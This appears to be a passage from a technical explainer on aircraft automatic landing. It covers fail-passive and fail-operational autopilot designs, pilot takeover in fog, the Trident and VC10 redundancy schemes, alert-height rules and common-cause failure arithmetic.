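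One in 1,000 is a generous allowance for equipment failures. The last 8 seconds, below 50 feet, are 0.0022 hours, so an autopilot that failed about once every two hours would still meet the limit. Real autopilots are far more reliable. If each of the two lanes fails once in 10,000 hours, one of them will fail below 50 feet on about one approach in 2.2 million. That leaves nearly all of the allowance for nuisance disconnects and outside causes such as a lost radio signal.

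EASA's compliance advice suggests that manufacturers may need to measure the monitored quantities in flight and estimate how likely each is to reach its warning threshold. This is more informative than counting disconnections, because 100 test approaches may produce none, but every approach shows how close the lanes came to disagreeing. A few near misses would reveal that the errors are not Gaussian.

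### The pilot as the second channel

When a fail-passive system disconnects, no other autopilot takes over, so the pilot is the second channel. If disconnections are as frequent as the rule allows, pilots can fatally mishandle at most one takeover in 10,000 without exceeding the Air Registration Board's target of one fatal accident in ten million.

Nobody has shown by direct trial that pilots meet this standard. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 takeovers without a fatal mistake.

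The requirement on the pilot is easier to meet if the autopilot performs better than the rule demands. With the 7σ threshold and perfectly Gaussian errors, nuisance disconnects would occur once in 34,000 approaches, and the pilot could fail one takeover in about 300. If the occasional sample were disturbed, the pilot could fail only one in about 5,600. A modest error in the designer's assumptions about noise would therefore reduce the pilot's allowable failure rate by a factor of nearly 20.

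A second channel also has to survive whatever disabled the first. A pilot who goes around in fog needs to see the aircraft's attitude and airspeed, so EASA expects manufacturers to consider faults that would disable both the automatic landing system and the displays that show this information. They must also consider whether the flight director, which shows the pilot which way to steer, would fail along with the autopilot. If an engine fails, the autopilot should stay engaged so that the pilot doesn't have to handle the engine failure and the loss of the autopilot at once.

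EASA says the go-around must be safe from any point down to touchdown and must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Other automatic equipment can make it less safe. On many aircraft, for example, spoilers, which are panels on the wings, rise automatically at touchdown to destroy lift. If they rose when the wheels brushed the runway during a go-around, the aircraft would lose lift just when it needed to climb. Manufacturers must also demonstrate manual landings after a disconnection, at different weights and in different winds, and must make more of them if a disconnection is more likely.

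Pilots get little practice at any of this. In 1977 the FAA required captains to demonstrate a go-around from a very low height in a simulator at least once a year.

### Taking over in fog

For much of the 1970s, regulators doubted that a pilot could be the backup in thick fog. Brown and Gurney (1979), in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, wrote that the generally accepted requirement for landing in a runway visual range below 400 metres was a fail-operational system, such as the Trident's. Both worked at Bedford for the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the British government's aviation research body. They described this view as international, but European authorities differed in how they applied it. The French had let the Caravelle land in 200 metres with what was apparently a single-channel autopilot. British caution was understandable, because the British were aiming for no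 more than one accident in ten million landings and nobody had measured how well pilots could take over in fog.

The reasons for reconsidering were partly economic. Brown and Gurney pointed out that if a simpler fail-passive autopilot was good enough, airlines could land existing aircraft in worse weather and earn more revenue. They also thought that the old requirements, by then nearly ten years old, did not reflect improvements in avionics, lighting and the understanding of fog.

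In fog, a pilot at decision height can see only a short strip of ground. At a decision height of 50 feet, the pilot's eyes in a small jet might be 65 feet above the runway. If the nose hides everything more than 15 degrees below the horizon, the nearest visible point is about 75 metres ahead. With a visibility of 200 metres, the pilot sees a strip about 125 metres long, which the aircraft crosses in less than two seconds at 140 knots. In a large jet, with the pilot's eyes at 85 feet, the strip shrinks to about 100 metres. When the FAA first allowed fail-passive landings with a 50-foot decision height, it limited them to aircraft no larger than the Boeing 727, DC-9 or 737. Its reasons included the height of the pilot's eyes above the wheels, the width of the landing gear and the height of the glideslope antenna.

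The Bedford researchers tested pilots in simulators and in aircraft. *BLEU in the 1970s*, by an RAF pilot who flew the trials from 1975 to 1977, describes the method. The main aircraft was the Hawker Siddeley 748, a twin-engined turboprop. On clear days, a device called a "fog blind" covered the left-hand windscreen and gradually opened to reveal as much of the ground as the scientists had chosen. In real fog, the crew flew repeated autopilot approaches. The pilot on the left looked out and decided whether to land, while the other watched the instruments. They changed places after three approaches because the first pilot was starting to recognise the lights.

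The scientists also sometimes gave the left-hand pilot a false localizer reading, so that the runway appeared to one side of where the pilot expected it. The pilot then had to judge in seconds whether a quick S-turn would be safe. The other pilot's instruments showed the true position throughout.

In *CATIII operations. Go around below DH*, pilots' forum contributor safetypee (2009) summarised an RAE report's results from the programme. When pilots took over at the decision height, they managed some landings in visibilities as low as 150 metres, but their success rate began to fall once visibility dropped below 220 metres. Pilots did better when the researchers simulated an autopilot failure below the decision height. They landed successfully every time at 200 metres, and the lowest visibility in which they landed was 120 metres.

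A later failure was easier to handle because the autopilot had already brought the aircraft closer to the runway, so the pilot had less left to do. The report concluded that manual landings were feasible at 240 metres and below, given a 50-foot decision height and an accurate autopilot.

These results are encouraging, but they are far from showing a failure rate as low as one in 10,000. The summary does not give the number of landings, and even 50 successes out of 50 would be consistent with a true failure rate of 6%. The pilots also knew they were taking part in a test. On the other hand, the researchers counted only each pilot's first and second attempts in given conditions, to keep practice from improving the results, and airline crews receive specific training. Speed also matters, because a visibility of 200 metres gives a pilot nearly four seconds of warning at 100 knots but less than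 three at 140.

American researchers were more pessimistic. In *Pilot Factors Considerations in See-To-Land*, Swartz, Condra and Madero (1976) drew on about 270 approaches by the US Air Force in a T-39 Sabreliner, a small jet. The Air Force had flown it in visibilities down to 150 feet, and later down to 400 feet with a head-up display. Swartz and colleagues concluded that pilots could not rely on landing by sight in conditions much worse than Category II. They argued that a landing in worse conditions was in effect blind, and that airlines should not use a fail-passive autopilot or a head-up display to qualify for Category IIIa. Fog can thicken from one second to the next, so a pilot who sees enough at the decision height may not see enough during the flare.

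They also reported an argument by Larry DeCelles, an airline captain who represented the American pilots' union. DeCelles held that a pilot cannot judge the descent without seeing the point on the runway that the aircraft is descending toward. At the decision height of 50 feet on a 3-degree path, that point is about 950 feet ahead. The minimum visibility for Category IIIa was then 700 feet, so a pilot landing in that visibility would not see it.

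The FAA accepted fail-passive landings the following year. In effect, it answered that the pilot did not need to be able to land by sight from 50 feet, because the autopilot would normally do the landing and the pilot could go around if it failed. DeCelles's argument is still a good reason not to land by hand after a failure, but it is a weaker objection to a go-around, which a pilot can fly on instruments.

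A disconnection alerts the pilot, who may have more trouble with an autopilot that stays engaged while flying slightly off course. *A Final Report of the FAA Low Visibility Simulation* (Oliver, 1989) describes an FAA programme of more than five years on pilots' ability to detect and correct such errors. Pilots qualified on the Boeing 727 flew a simulator through various combinations of fog, wind and mechanical fault. In another simulator experiment, 18 airline pilots flew about 700 approaches with three levels of fault warning. They were best at noticing failed displays and quiet autopilot failures when they had the full set of warning lights.

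Airlines still disagree about what the pilot should do next. Andrew_Flora (2009), a test engineer at the Ukrainian manufacturer Antonov, wrote in the same forum thread while preparing the An-148 regional jet for its first Category III approval. The engineer favoured a go-around after any failure below 50 feet, while colleagues thought the pilot could land by hand. The engineer quoted Boeing 777 instructions in which a missed approach "would normally be the only safe course of action". Replies from fantom, Denti and colleagues (2009) described various rules. One 737 operator let pilots continue if they could see enough. An Airbus A320 operator allowed a manual landing in Category II but required a go-around in Category III. Under a regional jet's low-visibility checklist, the pilot "should" go around in a light crosswind and "must" do so if the crosswind exceeded 10 knots.

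These are pilots' own accounts and may be out of date, but they suggest that two crews in identical aircraft may have trained for different manoeuvres. That makes it harder to treat "the pilot" as one component with one failure rate.

EASA allows a "super fail-passive" system, which has extra features such as automatic rollout and an automatic go-around, to operate in lower visibility than a simpler one. According to safetypee, if such a system fails when visibility is below 200 metres, a go-around is normally compulsory rather than left to the pilot's judgement.

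### Adding a head-up display

A head-up display puts flight instruments and guidance symbols on a transparent screen in front of the pilot's eyes. The symbols appear far away, so the pilot can see them and the runway without refocusing. In simulated approaches, all but one of the pilots kept looking through the display after coming out of the cloud, rather than glancing between the windscreen and the panel as they would have without it. They took over from the autopilot quickly and smoothly with or without the display. Its main benefit therefore comes after the takeover, when a symbol still shows where to steer and when to raise the nose, so the pilot no longer depends on a few lights in the fog.

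In some aircraft, pilots use the display instead of landing automatically. One flies by hand, following the symbols, while the other monitors. One contributor to the forum thread had just landed this way with 58 passengers aboard, in a reported visibility of 200 metres. The runway lights came into view at 70 feet, 20 feet above the decision height.

In a *hybrid* system, the autopilot lands the aircraft and a guidance display is the backup. In 1977, the FAA was already willing to treat this combination as fail-operational, whether the guidance appeared on a head-up display or on the instrument panel. The backup had to calculate the flare independently of the autopilot, and a pilot of average skill had to be able to land with it as consistently as the FAA required of an automatic system. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) still allows hybrid systems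 but may require a special demonstration first.

A hybrid makes part of the safety argument much easier to support. EASA requires the total loss of a fail-operational system below the alert height to be extremely remote, which means no more than one in ten million per flight hour. With 90-minute flights, that is 1.5 in ten million landings. If the autopilot drops out once in 1,000 landings, the guidance can be missing at the same moment no more than about once in 6,700:

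0.00000015 ÷ 0.001 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700

A display that failed once in 1,000 hours would do far better than this, with about a one in 180,000 chance of failing in the last 20 seconds. Engineers can support such a figure with component records, which they cannot do for a pilot's ability to land by sight. The pilot still has to follow the guidance correctly, but that is easier to practise and measure.

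The display also introduces a new failure mode, because a faulty one could direct the pilot to steer left while the autopilot is correctly holding the centreline. EASA's rules require that display failures not lead the pilot to disconnect a working autopilot and follow the bad guidance. Without further information, the pilot, like a monitor comparing two lanes, could see that the display and autopilot disagree but not which one is wrong. To find out, the pilot can look for the centreline lights, if the fog is thin enough, or ask what the other pilot's instruments show.

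## Fail-operational systems: finishing the landing after a fault

A fail-passive system relies on the pilot as its backup. Engineers who wanted aircraft to land when the pilots might see nothing had to build the backup into the equipment. Speakers at an FAA symposium in Atlantic City in September 1963 presented both views. Saul and Wilson (1963), in *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft*, described a system with one monitored autopilot, which Douglas recommended for its DC-9. They counted the pilot, the co-pilot and the autopilot as three separate ways of controlling the approach, so they saw no need for a second autopilot. But the system only had to bring the aircraft down to 100 feet, where the pilots would either see the runway or go around.

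Engineers from two British companies described autopilots meant to land without any outside view. McKinlay, of Smiths, presented the Trident's *triplex* system, in which three channels drive the controls together. Howard, of Elliott, presented the VC10's *duplicate-monitored* system, which has two self-checking channels, one on standby to replace the other.

### Three channels on one output

The Trident's autopilot had three channels for pitch and three for roll. Each channel was a single lane with its own servomotor, the electric motor that moves the controls, and did not need to check itself. Easson (2011), who worked at the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in the 1950s, wrote in *The development of Automatic Landing*, a thread on a pilots' forum, that the three channels had no common elements. A fitter who maintained the Tridents recalled one exception in the same thread: there were only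 two air data computers, which work out airspeed and height from air pressure.

The three motors for each axis drove a common output. Between each motor and the output was a torque switch, which disconnected the motor if the twisting force became too great. Suppose a Trident is at 80 feet when channel A suffers a hardover:

1. Before the fault, all three channels command about one degree of up elevator. Their motors turn together, with almost no force between them.
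2. Channel A's command runs towards eight degrees down. Its motor pushes the output one way while the motors of B and C hold it in place.
3. The force in A's torque switch reaches the limit, and the switch disconnects A's motor.
4. B and C flare the aircraft and land it. The elevator has hardly moved.

A's switch trips first because A's motor is pushing against both B's and C's. If friction and the load from the controls are small enough to ignore, the torque from A must equal the torque from B and C combined. If every switch is set to trip at 10 units, A's switch trips when B and C are carrying only 5 each. The switch settings can therefore vary a little without the wrong channel dropping out.

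Once A has gone, this advantage disappears. If C fails next, B and C push against each other with equal force and either switch could trip first, so the whole autopilot must disconnect. According to McKinlay, when one channel was lost, the system switched to this two-channel state automatically without shutting down the others, and a failure in pitch did not affect roll.

Even without a fault, the motors pushed against each other slightly, and early Tridents had nuisance disconnects. Easson writes that the industry eventually fixed the disconnects with torque switches that had a controlled amount of *lost motion*, or slack. Small differences between the motors took up the slack without creating much force. But like a wide threshold on a comparison monitor, the slack also let a faulty channel move further before its switch tripped.

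Smiths fitted only two channels for the rudder, which lined the aircraft up with the runway just before touchdown. The company judged that losing automatic rudder control was unlikely to endanger the aircraft, provided the rudder disengaged without a jolt.

### Two channels that check themselves

The VC10 carried two complete autopilots, each with a main lane that could fly the aircraft and a comparison lane that checked the main one. *Flight Development of the VC10 toward Automatic Landing Capability* (Dirs, 1966) describes each autopilot as "fail soft", meaning that its failure would barely disturb the aircraft. The system could switch automatically from one autopilot to the other, so the landing could continue if one failed, which made the two fail-passive autopilots together a fail-operational system.

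Elliott did not duplicate every part within a channel. Howard described three ways of detecting a fault, and the VC10 used all of them:

- *Direct measurement.* A circuit in the glideslope receiver checked that the radio signal was strong enough and carried the right tones.
- *Comparison.* Two computers calculated the flare separately, and a comparator checked that their commands agreed.
- *Performance.* If a servomotor lagged too far behind its command, the system treated it as failed.

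Howard thought direct measurement would be impossible for the flare, because the correct command changes from moment to moment and can be checked only against another calculation. Comparing two lanes also made the safety analysis manageable. Elliott could not list every way each component might fail, but with two lanes its engineers needed a detailed analysis only of the comparator and of the places where one fault could affect both lanes.

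The comparator had to be safe even if it failed. While the two lanes agreed, it produced an alternating signal that kept an amplifier oscillating, and the amplifier held a pair of relays closed. If the lanes disagreed, the signal stopped, the relays opened and the channel disconnected. A broken wire or failed component in the comparator had the same effect, so a comparator fault would disconnect the channel unnecessarily rather than leave a faulty lane in control.

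The same hardover in a VC10 would go like this:

1. At 80 feet, channel 1 is flying the aircraft. Channel 2 is calculating the same landing, and its machinery follows channel 1's movements without controlling anything.
2. The command from channel 1's main lane runs towards eight degrees down, while its comparison lane stays at one degree up.
3. The comparator's relays open and channel 1 disconnects.
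4. A changeover relay puts channel 2 in control, and channel 2 flares and lands the aircraft.

If the fault is in channel 2, that channel disconnects and channel 1 carries on. Only about half of all faults therefore require a changeover, as Lumsden points out.

| | Trident | VC10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes for pitch | three | four, in two pairs |
| How the system finds a fault | one motor strains against the other two | the two lanes in a channel disagree |
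| Response to a first fault | remove the faulty channel | remove the faulty channel and, if it was in control, switch to the other |
| Faults that end the automatic landing | any two channels | one lane in each pair, or a failed changeover |
| Automatic landings in service | more than 50,000 by 1980 | about 3,500 |

Elliott's design was supposed to be cheaper and lighter than three channels, but according to Lumsden the difference turned out to be small. More importantly, the two systems responded differently to a fault. In the Trident, two good channels were already moving the elevator, so the system only had to remove the bad one. The VC10 had to remove one channel and bring in another, a few seconds from the ground. One of Saul and Wilson's stated design aims had been to keep switching in vital circuits to a minimum at low altitude, because the switching could itself go wrong.

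Both designs also needed redundancy outside the autopilot. Webber and Page, who described plans for a similar system on the smaller BAC One-Eleven, insisted on redundancy in every part of it, including the mechanical controls and the electricity supply. Each autopilot would have its own generator. If one generator failed, the other would normally take over its load, so the autopilots would not have to change over as well. This redundancy was hard to justify on a short-haul aircraft. Webber and Page estimated that the equipment might add nine or ten per cent to the aircraft's price, compared with three or four per cent for a long-range jet.

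They therefore offered airlines a series of steps, from a single autopilot to full automatic landing. An intermediate version was fail-operational only in pitch and speed control. It would handle the flare, where a fault is most dangerous, and leave the pilot to steer.

### How likely is a second fault?

Suppose each lane fails once in 1,000 hours, and the period that matters is the last 20 seconds, from 200 feet through the flare to touchdown. The chance that a particular lane fails in that time is:

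0.001 × 20/3,600 ≈ 5.6 in a million

This is about one landing in 180,000. The Trident's arrangement loses the automatic landing if any two of its three lanes fail. There are three possible pairs (A and B, A and C, or B and C), so the chance is:

3 × (5.6 in a million)² ≈ 9 in 100 billion

In the VC10's arrangement, a channel disconnects if either of its two lanes fails, which has a chance of about 11 in a million. Both channels have to go:

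(11 in a million)² ≈ 12 in 100 billion

The two results are close because the designs have a similar number of pairs of lane failures that disable the system. Four lanes make six pairs. Two of those pairs each consist of both lanes in one channel, and losing both still leaves the other channel working. The remaining four pairs disable the system, compared with three in the triplex design.

Spare lanes improve the odds enormously. A single lane would fail during one landing in 180,000, but three lanes would lose their majority in only about one landing in 11 billion. This result rests on a list of assumptions:

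- Each lane fails independently of the others.
- Every lane is working when the aircraft reaches 200 feet.
- The failure rate is constant, and does not rise close to the ground.
- The system detects every fault and disconnects the right lane or channel.
- The VC10's changeover always works.
- Healthy lanes never cause a nuisance disconnect.
- The radio beams, power supplies and control surfaces keep working.

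The most important assumption is that the lanes fail independently. Multiplying 5.6 in a million by itself is correct only if the failure of one lane doesn't make the failure of another more likely. If a single event, such as a power surge or a flaw in a shared component, can disable two lanes, its probability has to be added to the result. That result is only 9 in 100 billion, so even a very rare event of this kind would account for most of the total.

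The requirement that everything works at 200 feet has almost as large an effect. Over a whole 90-minute flight, two of the same three lanes would fail about once in 150,000 flights. The final 20 seconds are 270 times shorter, and because both faults have to occur within them, the risk is 270 × 270, or about 73,000, times lower. The risk is only this low if a check late in the approach confirms that no lane has already failed. If one lane has failed undetected by 200 feet, a failure in either of the other two ends the automatic landing, and the chance of that is about one in 90,000.

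Elliott's engineers looked for faults that could stay hidden and tried to make them detectable. For example, the pilot could adjust the autopilot with pitch wheels, which turned two electrical controls, one for the main lane and one for the comparison lane. During the flare, a solenoid (an electromagnet that moves a part) held these controls in position. If it lost power, a spring would return both controls to the centre at once. Both lanes would then receive the same wrong input, and their outputs might still match, so the engineers added a switch that would disconnect the autopilot as the spring moved.

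That left the possibility that the switch had jammed earlier without anyone noticing. The designers arranged the circuit so that a jammed switch would keep current from reaching the solenoid the next time the pilot engaged the autopilot. The pitch wheels would then have no effect, and the pilot would report the fault long before it could affect a landing.

The channel in control fails in about one landing in 90,000. If the changeover then failed once in 100 attempts, the VC10 would lose the automatic landing about once in nine million landings. That is some 900 times more often than in the original calculation, which assumed that the changeover always works. For changeover failures to end fewer automatic landings than two independent faults do, the changeover would have to fail less than about once in 90,000 attempts.

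### Why the VC10 lost its autoland

Changeover between channels was one of the VC10's weak points in service. Lumsden writes that when the first channel disconnected, the second was very often slightly out of step with it. The aircraft then made a small manoeuvre as the second channel took control, which caused that channel to disconnect too.

Howard's paper suggests how a manoeuvre could do this. Under some disturbances, a signal from the gyroscope that measured pitch or roll rate could make the main lane differ from the comparison lane even though both were healthy. Elliott therefore fed the same gyroscope signal to both lanes. This made the lanes less independent, and the company tested the possible gyroscope failures to check that their effect on the aircraft was acceptable. A jolt at changeover could have caused similar differences.

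The problem undermined an important part of the safety argument. Howard had reasoned that in a fail-operational system a nuisance disconnect would only cause a changeover. Even one every 50 hours would be safe enough, he wrote, although unacceptable for maintenance and for the crew's confidence. This holds if the channels disconnect independently. At one nuisance disconnect per 50 hours, a given channel disconnects in the last 20 seconds of one landing in 9,000, and both do in one in 81 million. But if half of all changeovers trip the second channel, the aircraft loses both channels in one landing in 18,000.

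Elliott's actual target, much stricter than 50 hours, was no more than one nuisance disconnect in 1,000 hours from each monitored section of each channel. The airline BOAC and the manufacturers made many changes, but the rate never became acceptable for Category III. Lumsden adds that it took too long to find out whether each change had worked.

When the system stayed connected, its errors in height and sideways position at 150 feet were only inches, according to Lumsden. The Super VC10 gained approval for Category II in 1969, and BOAC hoped to reach Category IIIa by January 1971.

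BOAC also had trouble keeping all the equipment working at the same time. In *Radio Development on the VC10*, Mitchell recalls from the airline's engineering side that every function was in effect done four times, and all four had to work before an aircraft could meet the Category III standard. Mitchell spent about a year improving the radio altimeters, which then worked perfectly, but the autoland as a whole still did not perform. The manufacturer proposed expensive modifications to the other units.

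Mitchell then calculated the probability that all the units would keep working for four weeks, the average time needed to restore an aircraft to Category III standard after a defect. The result was that, at best, one aircraft in the fleet would be qualified half the time. The manufacturer's specialists checked the calculation and found that Mitchell had left out the wiring, so the true result was slightly worse.

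The failure rate used in the earlier calculation, one failure per lane every 1,000 hours, gives a similar result for an aircraft that flies ten hours a day, or 280 hours in four weeks.

| Lanes that must all work | Chance that none fails in four weeks |
|---|---|
| One | 76% |
| Three | 43% |
| Four | 33% |

Adding lanes makes it much less likely that the aircraft will lose its autopilot during a landing, but more likely that something will need repair. A lane that fails once in 1,000 hours is reliable enough for the safety calculation, but that failure rate is poor for an airline that wants its aircraft ready whenever there is fog.

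BOAC seldom needed automatic landing. Many of its VC10s flew to Africa and Asia, where fog was rarely a problem, while British European Airways sent its Tridents to cities that were often foggy. BOAC asked its pilots to make automatic landings in good weather to gather evidence for approval. Former crew members say on the second page of *The development of Automatic Landing* that many resisted. Long-haul pilots made few landings and wanted to fly them by hand to stay in practice, and they did not trust the system. Their resistance left BOAC with less evidence that the autopilot worked.

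In 1973 BOAC's successor, British Airways, decided that the programme was not viable. It removed the autoland equipment and returned the aircraft to Category I limits. Lumsden thinks one of the main reasons was almost certainly that the system had been useful on only a few occasions.

The VC10's failure does not show that two self-checking channels are worse than three voting ones. The Trident had nuisance disconnects too, but its airline had a stronger reason to persist. Easson describes Concorde's system as basically an improved VC10 system with better electronics. By 1980, Concorde had made nearly 1,500 automatic landings with passengers.

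### Voting in software

The VC10, the One-Eleven and Concorde all used analogue computing, as *The development of multiple redundant flight control systems for high integrity applications* notes. Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar moved some of the voting from mechanical parts into electronics. *Design and Development of the Fail Operative Automatic Landing System* (1969) describes "new electronic voting techniques" for that aircraft. Digital computers made both classic arrangements easier to build.

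The Boeing 777 has three autopilot computers, like the Trident, but instead of pushing against each other, they send their commands to the flight-control computers, which take the middle value. If the commands are 1.0, 1.1 and 8.0 degrees, the elevator moves to 1.1. A single faulty command cannot pull the result outside the range of the two good ones, even before any monitor has reacted. The system still has to identify the bad computer and exclude it, because with two values left there is no middle one.

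The Airbus A320 is closer to the VC10, with two autopilots that each have internal monitoring. The crew engages both for an automatic landing, and one flies while the other stands by to take over. Digital calculations do not drift as analogue circuits do, so it is easier to keep the standby matched to the active autopilot. Their sensors can still differ, and designers have to set thresholds for those differences.

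Crews can see how much redundancy they have. The 777 displays "LAND 3" when all three autopilots are available and "LAND 2" when the system is only fail-passive. The A320 uses "CAT 3 DUAL" and "CAT 3 SINGLE". The FAA now discourages the use of category names for this purpose in new designs, because the crew or the runway may not qualify for the category shown, and its definition may change. It suggests labels such as "LAND 3" or "DUAL" instead.

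### Above and below the alert height

The alert height determines whether the system alerts the crew to a first fault and whether the landing continues. If the alert height is 200 feet, the system alerts the crew when one channel fails at 600 feet, but not when it fails at 120 feet.

The FAA requires the system to suppress any alert that reports only a change from fail-operational to fail-passive, from the alert height until the end of the rollout. Two current airliners, the A320 and the 777, behave this way. The A320's displayed landing capability freezes at 100 feet, its alert height. Below 200 feet, the 777's display can change only to show that no automatic landing is available.

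| What happens | Above the alert height | Below the alert height |
|---|---|---|
| One redundant channel fails | Alert; the crew goes around or uses a higher decision height | No alert; the system lands the aircraft as a fail-passive one |
| The whole automatic landing system fails | Warning; the pilot takes over and goes around | Warning; the pilot takes over and goes around or lands by hand |

Hiding a fault from the crew makes sense because the alert could do more harm than the fault. If one lane fails at 200 feet, the chance that another fails before touchdown is about one in 90,000, using the figures above. If another does fail, the autopilot should still disconnect cleanly and leave the pilot a chance to recover. A caution light at 80 feet might lead the crew to abandon a landing that was going well, or to look down at the instruments just as the runway lights appeared.

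If the lane fails at 1,000 feet, about 85 seconds remain, and the chance of another failure in that time is about one in 21,000. That is not dramatically higher than the risk of continuing after a failure closer to the runway. The difference is that a go-around from 1,000 feet is routine, and the crew has time to think and can try again or divert. A go-around close to the runway is riskier, and it avoids less risk because there is less time left for another failure.

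Suppressing these alerts is acceptable only if the crew is still told about faults that need action. The system must warn the crew if it fails completely. Many aircraft also warn the pilots when the aircraft strays too far from the radio beam, whatever the cause. The FAA does not require this warning, but it accepts designs that meet the European criteria. Those criteria require an alert within one second of the deviation passing a limit from which a pilot could still land safely without exceptional skill. The warning must be active from 300 feet down to at least 50 feet, although the warning for vertical deviation may stop at 100 feet.

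The FAA allows first faults below the alert height to be fairly common. For rollout systems, it requires fewer than one loss of fail-operational status per 1,000 approaches, counted from 200 feet until the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. If three lanes each fail once in 1,000 hours, one of them would fail during the last 20 seconds of about one landing in 60,000. Most of the allowance is therefore left for nuisance disconnects and other interruptions, as in a fail-passive system.

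### When the whole system fails

Regulators are much stricter about losing the entire system. The FAA applies two limits below 200 feet:

- Total loss with a warning must be extremely remote. At 90 minutes per flight, this means no more than one in about 6.7 million landings.
- Total loss without a warning must be extremely improbable, or no more than one in about 670 million landings.

EASA (2022) also requires total loss to be extremely remote, and tells manufacturers to take special precautions against redundant parts disconnecting at the same time, as happened on the VC10. The automatic throttle must also be fail-operational unless losing it would have only a minor effect.

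The calculated figures for three or four lanes, 9 and 12 in 100 billion, are less than a thousandth of the limit for total loss with a warning, but they cover only independent faults in the lanes. The VC10 example with a nuisance disconnect every 50 hours and unreliable changeovers has one loss in 18,000 landings, which would be about 370 times the limit.

A manufacturer that meets these limits must still include the pilot in its safety case. The FAA requires it to demonstrate that, after a total loss, the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and either land and slow down safely or go around. EASA asks for much the same evidence on go-arounds and manual landings as for a fail-passive system. If the manufacturer demonstrates the landings in a simulator, the view from the cockpit must represent the visibility for which it wants approval. An autopilot approved to continue after a fault has therefore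 always had a pilot watching and able to intervene.

Redundancy makes the landing depend much less on the pilot. A fail-operational system that only just met the limit for total loss would disconnect about 1.5 times in ten million landings. If nothing else caused an accident, the pilot would need to save the aircraft in one of every three disconnections to stay within the Air Registration Board's target. With a fail-passive system that disconnects as often as the rules allow, the pilot would need to save it in 9,999 of every 10,000.

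The takeover may be harder, however, because the fog can be thicker. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers the minimum runway visual range of 300 feet in less than 1.3 seconds. A pilot who loses the autopilot in those conditions is unlikely to be able to judge a landing by eye, and would normally have to go around on instruments.

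## Faults that redundant channels share

Three lanes that fail independently lose their majority in about one landing in 11 billion. Now suppose that one lane failure in 100 comes from something that all three lanes depend on, such as the electricity supply, and stops them together. The chance that a given lane fails in the last 20 seconds is 5.6 in a million, so the chance of losing all three at once is:

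0.01 × (5.6 in a million) ≈ 6 in 100 million

That is about 600 times the risk from independent failures alone, even though 99% of failures still affect only one lane. The risk is higher because a shared cause requires only one unlikely event, whereas two independent failures require two within the same 20 seconds.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. The result depends on it almost entirely:

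| Share of lane failures that stop every lane | Chance of losing the automatic landing |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 11 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 180 million |
| 1% | 1 in 18 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1.8 million |

At 1%, the system meets the FAA's limit for a total loss with a warning (one in 6.7 million landings) but far exceeds the limit for a loss without a warning (one in 670 million). A power failure is usually obvious, but a false signal that all three lanes follow triggers no warning.

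Improving the lanes or adding more of them reduces the shared risk less than the independent risk. Making each lane ten times more reliable cuts the independent risk by a factor of 100 but the shared risk only by ten, and adding a fourth lane leaves the shared risk unchanged. Independent failures would be the larger risk only if shared causes accounted for fewer than about one in 60,000 lane failures. No airline could measure so small a fraction, because at one failure per 1,000 hours, even 60,000 failures would take 60 million hours of lane operation. Designers therefore look for whatever the lanes share and try to separate it.

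### Faults that stay hidden

A latent fault also spoils the multiplication, because one of the two failures has already happened when the landing begins. Take a monitor that fails silently once in 10,000 hours and that technicians check every 10 hours. The last check was on average five hours ago, so the chance that the monitor is dead is:

5 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 2,000

The monitored lane fails in the last 20 seconds of about one landing in 180,000. It fails there without a warning from its monitor on about one landing in 360 million, nearly twice the rate the FAA allows for a dangerous fault without a warning.

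An automatic test before landing shortens the period in which the monitor could have failed unnoticed. Typically, the system runs the test as it prepares to land, at around 1,500 feet. It feeds the monitor an artificial disagreement and checks that the monitor responds, while keeping the test signal away from the controls. From 1,500 feet the aircraft takes about two minutes to reach the runway, so a monitor that passes has only those two minutes in which to fail:

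(2/60) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1 in 300,000

Testing the monitor before landing is 150 times better than checking it every 10 hours. A dead monitor and a failed lane then coincide in about one landing in 54 billion. If the monitor fails the test, the crew still has time to go around or use a higher decision height. EASA lists checks before landing among those that a manufacturer's exposure times may depend on.

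The test helps only with faults it can detect. Suppose it covers 90% of the ways the monitor can fail, and the other 10% are found only by a workshop inspection every 500 hours. Those faults occur once in 100,000 hours, so they alone mean that the monitor will have failed on about one landing in 400, however often the automatic test runs.

### What the channels have in common

| Shared item | How it can affect every channel | Usual defence |
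|---|---|---|
| Power supplies | A surge or a failed generator disrupts all the computers | A separate supply for each channel, with switching that cannot connect a fault to the others |
| Wiring | Chafing or fire damages one bundle that serves several channels | Separate routes and connectors |
| Location | Debris, leaking water or heat reaches neighbouring units | Different equipment bays, or opposite sides of the aircraft |
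| Sensors | Several lanes use the same faulty gyroscope or altimeter | A sensor for each lane, and comparison between them |
| Maintenance | A technician repeats one mistake on every channel | Different technicians or different days, and a test after the work |
| Radio beam | Another aircraft distorts the signal that all the receivers use | Protected zones, monitors on the ground and a check against inertial sensors |

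Accidents elsewhere in aviation show why location and maintenance are on the list. In 1989, fragments from the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose pipes ran close together in the tail. In 1983, mechanics left the same small seals out of all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar, and all three leaked oil in flight.

The connections between channels also need isolation. Channels have to compare their results, but a wire that carries channel A's command to channel B can also carry an electrical fault. Designers put resistors, transformers or optical links in these connections so that information can pass but a short circuit in one channel does not pull down the voltage in the other.

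Separate channels give little protection against a weakness they share. The Boeing 787 has left and right radio altimeters, each with its own cables. The FAA's proposed *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* cited reports that the altimeters were more often failing to produce a usable height at low altitude, during approach and landing. The remedy is to replace the cables on both sides with thicker ones. According to EconoTimes' *FAA requires cable replacements on certain Boeing 787 aircraft*, the final rule takes effect on 14 December 2026. The second altimeter protects against one broken cable, but much less well against a type of cable that performs poorly on both sides. An error in shared software can also affect every channel in the same way.

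### A faulty unit that sends different values

Voting relies on every channel receiving the same value from a faulty unit, but in digital equipment the channels can receive different values. If a transmitter's voltage is too weak, one receiver may read a 1 where another reads a 0. If a message arrives slightly late, one computer may accept it while another rejects it.

Suppose computers A, B and C exchange their elevator commands, and A and B both calculate one degree up. C is faulty and sends one degree up to A but eight degrees down to B. Each healthy computer takes the middle of the three values, so both still get one degree up and the elevator moves correctly.

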